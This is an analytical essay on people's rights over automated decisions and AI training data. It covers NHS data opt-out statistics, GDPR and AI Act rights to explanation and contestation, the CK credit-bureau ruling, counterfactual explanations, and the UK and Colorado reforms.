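iPhone users seem to have refused tracking by advertisers more often once apps had to ask them. They had long been able to limit tracking through a setting in the privacy menu, but mobile analytics firms estimated that well under a third had done so. From April 2021, Apple required every app to ask before following a user across other companies' apps and websites. Estimates of the share who then refused range from about half to three quarters, depending on the firm and whom it counted.

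Apple changed both the wording of the choice and where it appeared, so this was not a controlled experiment. The word "track" puts people off, while a phrase like "improve the model for everyone" appeals to them. People might also mind AI training less than advertising. Still, the results make it hard to argue that most users who had left the old setting alone were content to be tracked.

### England's opt-out for health records

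The best figures on who uses an opt-out come from health records. Since May 2018, patients in England have been able to register a National Data Opt-out, which keeps confidential information about them out of research and planning but does not cover anonymous data. They can register through an app, a website, a phone line or their GP practice, according to NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard*. Everyone else's records are available by default. The opt-out isn't specific to AI, but the health service uses patient data to develop AI tools.

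NHS Digital's *[MI] National Data Opt-out, May 2023* (2023) reports that 3,342,755 people, or 5.35 percent of those registered with a GP, had opted out. By the end of May 2026 the rate had risen slightly to 5.62 percent, or about one patient in eighteen.

About two in five of these opt-outs date from a single month. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports an opt-out rate of 2.77 percent at the end of May 2021. The government had just announced a central database of GP records and given people until late June to opt out. Campaigners and newspapers spread the word, some misinformation circulated on social media, and 1.34 million people opted out in June, raising the rate to 4.97 percent. The government extended the deadline and then paused the scheme, but the rate did not fall. The right had existed for three years, but in those weeks people heard about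 it and had a deadline for using it.

A smaller rise in opt-outs followed in 2026, over the role of the American data company Palantir in the Federated Data Platform, which connects data held by local NHS organisations. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that James Frith, a health minister, put the rise at about 60,000 opt-outs in four months. He also said the opt-out rate before 2021 was below 1 percent, which the published counts contradict.

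These patients may not have got what they wanted, because another minister, Zubir Ahmed, had told Parliament in April 2026 that the opt-out did not apply to the platform at the time (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). By late September, 44,000 people had instead filed objections to the platform under data protection law (Stanciuc, *Palantir NHS data platform*, 2026).

### Choosing the wrong form

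Something similar had happened in 2021. England has a second, less familiar opt-out, which stops records from leaving the GP practice. This opt-out mattered most for a database of GP records, but the health service publicised the national one. medConfidential (2026), which campaigns for patients' control over their data, calculates that the national rate more than doubled while the GP rate rose only by about a quarter, from 2.59 to 3.3 percent. Even that increase may be overstated. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) gives the GP rate as 3.07 percent in December 2017, so the rise since then has been much smaller. Well over a million people objected in 2021, and most of them seem to have used a form that did not fully address their worry.

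Opting out had also become harder. Before 2018, according to medConfidential, a whole family could make both opt-outs with one paper form handed in at their GP practice. Afterwards, they needed the paper form for the GP opt-out, an online registration for each member aged 13 or over, and another paper form, sent by post, for younger children.

During the pandemic, the health service built a dataset of GP records that excluded people with the GP opt-out but not those with only the national opt-out. medConfidential says a research body later used this dataset to train an AI model, despite a promise to restrict it to pandemic purposes.

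Many people believe they have opted out when they have not. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that in a May 2026 survey of 1,279 adults across the United Kingdom, 27 percent thought they had opted out, about five times the official rate. Another 36 percent had not known that they could. The official rate covers only England, but that can't account for the gap. Some respondents may have been thinking of another refusal, such as a cookie banner or a setting in an app. People who wrongly think they have opted out have no reason to do so now, and they are counted in official statistics among those who never objected.

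Polls also suggest that a low opt-out rate is a poor measure of consent. medConfidential cites surveys in which nearly half of respondents, after hearing a neutral description of the rules, said they would opt out. Far fewer would follow through, since telling an interviewer takes no effort.

### Who opts out in England

Women opt out more often than men, and people in the middle of the age range opt out more often than the young or the very old. Tazare and colleagues found that 6.37 percent of people in their thirties had opted out by the end of June 2021, compared with 2.77 percent of those aged 90 and over. In earlier data on hospital outpatients, Piel and colleagues found that people in their sixties and seventies had opted out more often than those in their twenties. The publicity in 2021, much of it online, probably reached younger adults better.

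People in richer areas opt out more than people in poorer ones. Hutchings (2023) reports in *Questions of trust?* that the opt-out rate fell as deprivation rose, and that in 2023 it was about a third higher in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived. Piel and colleagues had found the same trend in 2017, while Tazare and colleagues saw no clear pattern in 2021. Both groups, however, used the deprivation of the area around each GP practice, which is a rough guide to deprivation where its patients live.

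medConfidential describes the official figures as "broadly flat" across levels of deprivation. This is partly a matter of what one is looking for. A third of a rate near 5 percent comes to less than two percentage points, which would matter little to a researcher worried about missing records. As a comparison of who uses a right, a difference of a third is substantial.

A local study gives some indication of the cause. Rowney and Gavhane (2024), in *Health data sharing*, used a commercial classification of postcodes to estimate opt-out rates for 65 types of neighbourhood in north-east England. The estimated rate was 5.2 percent among prosperous families in large green-belt homes and 1.6 percent among young families in rented terraces and flats. Part of this gap could reflect a difference in preferences, because 72 percent of the prosperous families were worried about the security of their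 data online, compared with 57 percent of the renting families. But younger couples and singles in flats had an estimated rate of 4.8 percent, even though they were no more worried than the renting families, at 56 percent. These couples and singles were about as well educated as the green-belt families and earned twice as much as the renting families. Rowney and Gavhane conclude that opting out is done by "those with the means to do so".

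The opt-out rates are estimates for types of area, and the method assumes that people who opt out resemble their neighbours. A well-off patient in a poor street would be counted as poor in all of these figures. The figures support the view that money and schooling help people to opt out, but they don't measure how much.

Opt-outs also affect others by weakening research that relies on the records. Tazare and colleagues considered a hypothetical study of a rare cancer in ten million adults. With complete records, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a given rise in cases. That chance would fall to 78 percent if one in twenty people opted out at random, and to 71 percent if one in five did. The larger problem is that people don't opt out at random, and researchers cannot correct for the characteristics of people whose records they can't see. medConfidential replies that researchers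 keep predicting serious damage but have yet to demonstrate any.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The data part of the Digital Omnibus would write the opt-out model for AI training into EU law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the Council's October 2026 position would let companies train on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, even if they have not first replaced names with codes. People would keep a right to object. The Commission's original proposal made that right unconditional, so people would no longer need to cite their particular situation when objecting.

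Supporters want simpler rules that apply the same way across Europe. They have a reasonable argument, because in May 2025 a court in Cologne and a regulator in Hamburg reached opposite views of the same training within days of each other. An opt-in would also reduce the data available to developers, probably by a lot, judging by the experiments on defaults. Meta's point about regional customs implies that European users would then get a worse product.

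In *KI*, published in September 2026, the privacy organisation noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls a leaked draft from the Irish presidency of the Council "digital expropriation". noyb reads the draft as declaring that AI companies' interests normally outweigh those of the people whose data they use, with no need to weigh them case by case. That would cover people who have never used the company's products, and things they typed into a social network decades ago.

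The weighing matters because it can protect people who do nothing. If the Cologne judges had found that users' interests came first, Meta would have had to leave out the posts of users in Germany who had never seen the form. If the law settles the balance in the company's favour, people must rely much more on their own objections. However, noyb was writing about a draft, a month before the governments agreed their position. That position still rests on the GDPR's existing article on lawful grounds, so how much weighing is still required will depend on the final wording.

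Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. According to noyb, Germany had wanted it to go further and also restrict people's rights to get information from AI companies and to have false data corrected, so its vote was not for stronger privacy.

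## The right to an explanation

An opt-out can keep a person's data out of future training, but it doesn't help someone who has already been refused a loan or a phone contract by a program and first needs to know why. In the United States, a lender generally has to give its reasons to the people it turns down, while in the European Union people usually have to ask for them.

### Reasons that arrive unasked

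American law calls the lender's letter an *adverse action notice*, and two statutes set its contents. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days and give its principal reasons. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just write that she missed the minimum score. If the lender relied on a file from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used, along with the main factors that lowered the score. It must also tell her that she has 60 days to get a free copy of her file and may dispute what is in it.

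If the reasons included a past default, the woman the bank confused with someone of the same name would see the mistake at once and know which credit bureau to write to.

A lender may still leave out the reasons and tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days, which makes the explanation available only on request again. Under the official commentary, a lender may also cite "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how it counted against her. Stewart (2026) adds in *Beyond Explanation* that an applicant whose notice cites a high debt-to-income ratio cannot check whether the lender calculated it correctly.

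### Reasons that Europeans have to request

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people, without being asked, that they use automated decisions and how these work. But organisations normally do this in a privacy notice, which they write before they have refused anyone. In Eurobarometer's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), a survey of 27,524 people across the EU, 13 percent of internet users said they read privacy notices in full and 37 percent said they did not read them at all.

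To learn about her own case, a person has to make an access request under Article 15(1)(h), which entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The answer is normally free and due within a month, though the organisation can take two more months if the request is complex. The right covers at least those decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bureaus can no longer argue that they only supply a number and the lender decides, so an applicant can demand an explanation from the bureau too.

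Scholars long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Recital 71 includes the words "right to obtain an explanation", but recitals guide the interpretation of a law and are not binding on their own. Article 22, which is binding, lists human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to contest, but no explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, concluded that organisations owed people only a general account of how a system works. They noted that Parliament had wanted an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out. They also noted that Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which apply before there is a decision to explain.

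Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) note in *The explanation dialogues* that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into national law. The Court of Justice settled the main point later, in 2025, largely in line with Selbst and Powles.

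Article 86 of the AI Act creates a further right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system, in fields such as credit, hiring, education and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even when a human makes the final decision, such as a loan officer who reads a score and then refuses the loan, a case that can fall outside the GDPR. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

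Applicants can't count on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply. Article 86 depends on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk. A lawyer could still argue that it has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from those rules.

| | US adverse action notice | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
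| Who has to act first | The lender | The affected person | The affected person |
| Decisions covered | Refusals of credit | Serious decisions by software alone | Serious decisions based on a high-risk system, including those a human makes |
| Who answers | The lender | The organisation responsible, which may be a credit bureau | The deployer |
| Applies from | The 1970s | May 2018 | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

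### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice had the chance to settle the dispute because one Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, kept pursuing her case. According to the Court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated assessment by a credit bureau, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

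CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic of the decision. The bureau appealed and claimed a trade secret. It had told her nothing about its method except that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand her score from that. The court gave the bureau two weeks to provide meaningful information or properly justify not providing it, according to a later account by Vienna's administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

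That order was final, but the bureau sent CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna, which enforces such orders, to enforce it. In January 2020 the city refused, saying the bureau had already told her enough. She challenged the refusal in the Vienna court, which considered that an enforcement office should not reopen a final judgment. Because the order did not specify what the bureau had to hand over, the court appointed an expert to determine that.

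The expert reported in February 2022. He wanted the bureau to disclose, at a minimum, the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. He also asked for a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

CK had reason to want a check, because the bureau had told her that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over 10 euros a month. The Vienna court thought it highly likely that this information was untrue. It asked the Court of Justice how much she was entitled to know and waited three years for the answer, partly because the Court of Justice paused her case until it had decided the SCHUFA case.

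On 27 February 2025 the judges recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". The bureau has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It might do this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her an algorithm or a description of every step isn't enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the judges held that EU law rules this out.

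However, the judges did not adopt the expert's list, which centered on a formula. They treated checking the accuracy of CK's data as a matter for the ordinary right of access. She is therefore entitled to an explanation she can understand, but not necessarily one she can verify. If the bureau gave the operator a worse rating than it reported to her, it must explain the difference.

By then CK had dealt with five authorities and courts. Five years and four months had passed since the order that gave the bureau two weeks, and the phone contract would have cost her 640 euros over the whole period. Her legal bills are not public, but she needed a lawyer in Luxembourg, where the bureau had four. The ruling did not end her case. According to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to decide the dispute.

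Other people can now rely on the ruling CK won. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit bureaus' trade association about it. In another case, someone had complained in December 2018 about a bureau's three-page reply, and the Federal Administrative Court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2024), had paused the proceedings until CK's case was decided. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the court ruled in May 2025, almost six and a half years after the complaint, and gave the bureau four weeks to explain. The bureau had denied making automated decisions. It emerged only during the court proceedings that the bureau had given companies scores for this person, and that the scores indicated very good creditworthiness.

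A newer case went faster. An energy customer made a request in December 2023 and complained in August 2024, with noyb acting on the customer's behalf. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided the case in September 2025, and noyb (2025) reports that both the bureau and the energy provider now have to explain the refusal. Even with specialist help, it took 21 months to get from request to decision, while the GDPR requires an answer within one to three months.

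In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court held that the general economic statistics used in a credit score are not the applicant's personal data, so she can't demand them on that basis. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the court did not decide whether a credit bureau must disclose them as part of an explanation.

### How often people ask, and what they receive

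These cases involve people who pursued their claims. In the Eurobarometer survey, 65 percent of respondents had heard of the right to access their data, and 18 percent said they had used it. For the right to have a say when decisions are automated, 41 percent had heard of it and 8 percent said they had used it.

Eight percent seems high for a right that had existed for ten months and that few lawyers could have described. The interviewers did not ask about explanations specifically. They gave a loan algorithm as their example, and some respondents may have counted any dispute with a bank. The survey also put the question to everyone, including people about whom no program had ever made a serious decision, so the 8 percent is not strictly a use rate.

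Later surveys suggest that access requests have become more common. In Cisco's *Consumer Privacy Survey* (2023), which covered 2,600 adults in twelve countries, 28 percent had asked an organisation about the data it held on them, up from 24 percent a year earlier. Cisco and the European survey covered different countries, so their results do not form a trend. Cisco's figure also does not show how many people wanted the reasons for a decision.

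*The honest data protection officer's guide to enable citizens to exercise their subject access rights* (L'Hoiry and Norris, 2015) describes a test in which researchers sent access requests to organisations in ten European countries, under the law that preceded the GDPR. The researchers did not get their data in 43 percent of cases. In 71 percent, the organisation ignored their question about automated decisions or failed to answer it as the law required.

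A second study, *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), found no lasting improvement from the GDPR. Between 2015 and 2019, Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann repeatedly sent access requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps. The companies fulfilled between 15 and 53 percent of the requests, depending on the round, and the share fell again after the GDPR took effect. About a fifth to a quarter of the companies could not be reached or never replied.

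For *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe and colleagues, 2022), volunteers in five countries asked 26 insurers how they had set the volunteers' own premiums. The replies were incomplete in various ways. The researchers suspected that differences between the language versions of the GDPR played a part, since the English version requires "meaningful" information and the Dutch version uses a word closer to "useful". The Court of Justice has since held that the information must satisfy all of these senses at once, so insurers now have less excuse for an incomplete reply.

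A full reply may still be hard to follow. State and colleagues showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of a credit decision and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The sample was tiny, but the participants work on AI and law, and most borrowers who are refused credit would presumably struggle more.

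### "You would have been approved if"

The Court of Justice's idea of telling a person how different data would have changed the result resembles a *counterfactual explanation*. This describes a small change in the person's circumstances that would have changed the model's decision, such as "You would have been approved if your card debt had been 1,200 euros lower." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Companies can use it without revealing how their models work, and people can understand the explanation without any mathematics.

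An applicant who accepts the decision can treat the sentence as advice. Computer scientists call this *recourse*, and its cost is the smallest change that flips the decision:

$$C(x) = \min_{x'} c(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = \text{approve}$$

Here $x$ stands for the applicant's present data, $x'$ for a changed version, $f$ for the model, and $c$ for the size of the change. The minimum should cover only changes she can make, because telling her that she would have been approved if she were ten years older does not help her.

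A lot depends on how $c$ measures size. In an invented example, a bank refuses two applicants who each owe 4,000 euros on their credit cards, and tells both that it would have approved them if they had owed 2,800.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income after tax | €3,400 | €1,700 |
| Rent, food and other essentials | €2,800 | €1,600 |
| Left over each month | €600 | €100 |
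| Time needed to repay €1,200 | 2 months | 12 months |

Recourse costs both applicants the same number of euros, but it takes the poorer applicant six times as long, and interest on the card debt would widen the gap. During that year the bank may also replace its model, and then she may no longer qualify even though she followed the advice.

Several different changes could usually reverse a decision, and the company chooses which one to mention. The poorer applicant might also have been approved for a slightly smaller loan, which she could have requested immediately. An explanation can therefore describe the model accurately and still be bad advice for the person who receives it.

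### Whether an explanation exposes a mistake

Recourse starts from the assumption that the refusal was right. If the bank told the woman with the namesake to pay off some debt, she might spend a year making up for someone else's default. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) separate recourse from *contestability*, in which a person presumes that the decision may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. They argue that the usual computer-generated explanations rarely supply such evidence.

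Suppose an applicant learns that she would have been approved with 10 euros less debt, and objects that two people so alike deserve the same answer. Sometimes a sharp line is justified, as when one applicant is 17 and the other 18. But even if she is right, this shows only that the model is wrong about one of them. The error may be in approving the hypothetical applicant with slightly less debt, whom the bank should also have refused. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other popular methods. Nearly every model makes some errors, so a bank can admit that its model does too and still stand by its refusal.

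People contesting a decision have stronger grounds when the data is wrong. If a loan applicant proves that a recorded fact is false, and the model approves her with the correct data, the bank can defend the refusal only by rejecting its own model's result. People can also present facts that the model never considered. For instance, a student whose work a program flags for cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, but must then show why they matter.

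Their remaining ground is *predictive multiplicity*. A bank could train a hundred models on the same data, by equally defensible methods and with about the same accuracy, and get different answers about one applicant. Suppose 70 refuse her and 30 approve her. If she deserves a refusal, 30 models are wrong about her, and if she deserves approval, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore misjudges her with a probability of at least 30 percent:

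$$P(\text{wrong}) \geq \min(\text{share that approve}, \text{share that refuse})$$

This is a good reason for a second look, but it doesn't prove that her bank was wrong to refuse her, since the bank may have picked one of the 70 models that were right. She also can't produce the figure herself.

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to make correct decisions and will accept good evidence, though they acknowledge that many real disputes are more hostile. They may also be slightly too critical of explanations. If a statement of reasons cites an incorrect fact, it can lead the person straight to the error, as it would for the woman with the namesake.

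People find errors when they see their data. The US Federal Trade Commission (2012), in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003*, had 1,001 consumers review their credit reports with a trained helper. About a quarter identified at least one potentially important error, and 21 percent disputed a report and got it changed. The correction moved about 5 percent into a better risk category. These results show what people can do with support, which few people who receive an adverse action notice have.

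Stewart studied 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries and in fields from hiring to criminal justice. For each case, Stewart recorded how good an explanation the affected people had received and how much evidence they had obtained about the system, such as its inputs, outputs or comparable cases.

In the 120 resolved cases, people with at least partial evidence won 101 of 109, while people without any won 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made hardly any difference. Among those with evidence, 94 percent won after a detailed explanation and 94 percent after none. In four cases, people received a detailed explanation but had no evidence, and they lost all four.

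Stewart describes a procedural gate, where people need evidence about how the system treated them, and a doctrinal gate, where the law has to recognise their claim. In six cases against online platforms, plaintiffs who had examined the recommendation algorithms in detail passed the first gate but failed at the second, because Section 230, an American statute, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

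The gap between 93 and 9 percent is less impressive than it looks, and Stewart does not claim that evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart also recorded partial access whenever plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so a well-founded case was likely to be counted in the group with evidence. One person did all the coding, and the group without evidence is very small. Government agencies and well-funded organisations brought 85 of the resolved cases, all with evidence, so the study provides little information about borrowers acting alone.

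Still, it fits the other paper's argument, and both make similar proposals. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to query the model with a limited number of alternative inputs. Stewart would give anyone who receives an adverse decision 30 days to request access to a test version, which they could try up to 50 times. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant named Maria changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

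Maria could run the test without a lawyer or access to the model's internals, but she would have to know about it, suspect that her age counted against her, and try the right change, all within a month of being turned down. Stewart suggests a standard set of 10 to 15 queries for characteristics such as age and sex, which would save her some guesswork. An employer could run the same set before rejecting anyone.

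## The right to contest an automated decision

A refused applicant who has found the mistake in her file still needs somebody with the power to change the decision. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a legal right to challenge such decisions. American proposals at the time concentrated on supervising AI systems as a whole. Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right as well, partly out of respect for the person. Being able to answer a decision about herself gives her a part in it, rather than leaving her merely subject to it.

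The other main argument for a right to contest is that individuals catch errors that general rules miss. A bank might test its program on a million past loans, find it equally accurate for men and women, and still not know that one woman's credit file confuses her with someone of the same name, a mistake she would spot immediately.

Kaminski and Urban also show that rights to contest vary widely in how much they specify in advance. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, an American who finds a wrong charge on her credit card statement has 60 days to write to the card issuer. The issuer must investigate by a deadline and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Unlike the Act, the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision doesn't list errors that entitle a person to win, so much depends on whoever reviews the case.

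### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's recitals give two examples of similarly significant decisions, the refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

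The word "solely" gives companies the easiest way to avoid this right. If a loan officer clicks "confirm" on every score, the bank can argue that a human decided. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this argument in their joint 2018 guidelines, which require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

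A company may still let software decide alone when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

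### A ban or a right to claim

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the opening words of Article 22 of the GDPR impose a ban or create a right that people must claim. If it is a right, a bank can let its program refuse applicants until one of them objects. If it is a ban, the bank needs one of the three exceptions before it uses the program, and an authority can act without a complaint from an applicant.

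Luca Tosoni argued for the narrower reading in *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021). The provision is worded as a "right" and appears in the chapter on individuals' rights, next to the right to object. Regulators treated it as a ban in their guidelines. They pointed out that the exceptions list the situations in which such decisions are allowed, which makes little sense if the decisions are allowed anyway until someone objects.

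The Court of Justice sided with the regulators in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to provide information and delete data that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to act, and OQ sued.

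The judges counted the score itself as an automated decision, partly because a lender usually can't explain how the bureau calculated it. They also described Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle", which people do not have to invoke individually. They left it to the German court to examine whether national law on credit scoring provided a valid exception.

The ban reading removes the burden of invoking the protection, but only where no exception applies. A bank that validly relies on the contract exception may let its program refuse the woman with the namesake, and she must then ask for a human to review the decision, explain the confusion and contest the result.

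The Commission's Digital Omnibus would reword Article 22 so that it states when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. That fits the Court's reading fairly well. But the proposal also loosens the contract exception, so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Regulators currently interpret necessity strictly and expect a company to use a less intrusive method if one would work.

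A reasonable argument for the change is that a human could make almost any decision given enough time, so under a very strict test the exception would almost never apply. But with the change, a bank would no longer have to show why its loan officers couldn't handle the applications, and more people would have to rely on contesting the result. For now, Article 22 applies in its present form.

### Britain's new default

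The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. British organisations may now let software make significant decisions alone on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including legitimate interests. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data.

The change probably matters most in areas like recruitment. An employer that uses software to filter thousands of applications would have struggled to show that this was necessary for a contract, and an applicant who needs the job can hardly consent freely. Under the new articles, the employer can rely on its legitimate interest in sorting applications efficiently.

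In return, Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The duty to inform applies without a request, but the other safeguards help only those who use them. A rejected applicant who does nothing therefore receives a notice but no longer has the protection of the old ban. A decision falls outside these articles if a human had "meaningful" involvement in it, and Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

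### Colorado replaces its AI act

Colorado made a similar change before its original law applied. The 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Under Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024), a deployer would have benefited from a presumption that it had taken such care if it followed specified steps, including a risk management programme and regular impact assessments, in which the deployer examines how its system might harm people. The act would also have given people rights they could exercise on request, including an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

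Legislators postponed the act to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, alleging that it violates the US Constitution in several ways (HR Dive, 2026). The US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. The parties, including Colorado's attorney general, then jointly asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April.

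A replacement bill, SB 26-189, reached the Senate four days later. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) describes the new act as decidedly narrower. The act imposes no duty of reasonable care and does not require risk programmes or impact assessments.

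The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will apply from 1 January 2027 to software that "materially influences" decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Exemptions include those for many health care organisations and for insurers that already follow a separate Colorado law.

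Developers and deployers still have some standing duties. Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses and known limitations, and both must keep records for at least three years. A deployer must tell people that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of a refusal or other adverse outcome, it must also send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it, along with an explanation of their rights.

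She has to invoke the remaining protections herself. Read literally, the act lets her ask for instructions on how to request her data and correct factual errors, not for the data or the corrections themselves. She cannot correct opinions, predictions or scores. She can also request human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

How much Coloradans lose from the change depends on what went wrong. The woman with the namesake may lose little, because the old duty of care concerned discrimination, and an impact assessment would probably not have caught one mixed-up file. An older job applicant whom a program scores lower because of her age has more to lose. She can't tell from her own rejection that the program does the same to others, but an employer checking all applicants' results for discrimination might have noticed. She can still sue under existing anti-discrimination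 law, but she has to find the evidence herself.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new notice, correction and review duties, and the act creates no new right to sue. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must generally give the company 60 days to fix it before he takes it to court. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* by the legislature's analysts, Armstrong and Vivek (2026). The act gives the attorney general's department $46,190 and two-fifths of one lawyer's post for one year to write the rules. The analysts expected complaints to add only a little work, which the department would handle alongside its other cases.

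The lawsuit could also delay enforcement. According to Armstrong and Vivek, the April order covers any legislation that amends the 2024 act and lasts until the attorney general has finished his rules and the court has ruled in xAI's case. If the order still stands on 1 January, people in Colorado will have new rights, but the only official who can enforce them will be barred from doing so.

### The fight over Colorado's rules

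The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. He published a first draft on 11 August and an interim draft on 6 October, and held a public hearing on 26 October.

The August draft by the Colorado Department of Law (2026) would make the rights much easier to use. Each adverse decision notice would have to link directly to the instructions, and companies could not make people open a new account to file a request. A company would have to state its principal reasons specifically, such as "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal standards." If a company got a fact from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's word would be enough to establish that the fact was wrong, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

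The draft calls for a human reviewer who did not make the original decision and, where feasible, does not work under the person who did. Managers could not steer the reviewer or retaliate, and the reviewer could not use automated decision software. A company that called a review commercially unreasonable would have to prove it with specific evidence. The draft presumes that review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing.

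Its worked examples show how much still depends on what the person writes. In one, software predicts that a tenant won't pay rent, and the landlord declines to renew the lease. The tenant asks for the data and sees a record of rule violations, some of which an investigation had cleared. The tenant sends proof, and the reviewer has to consider it. In another, a store refuses a shopper a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as designed, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the cut-off, and ends the review.

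The woman with the namesake could easily get the second kind of review, because the software in her case worked as designed but used someone else's default. If her request says only that the refusal is unfair, the reviewer could confirm the refusal without opening the credit file. To win, she would have to find the false entry and get it corrected. The company would then have to redo the decision with the correct data.

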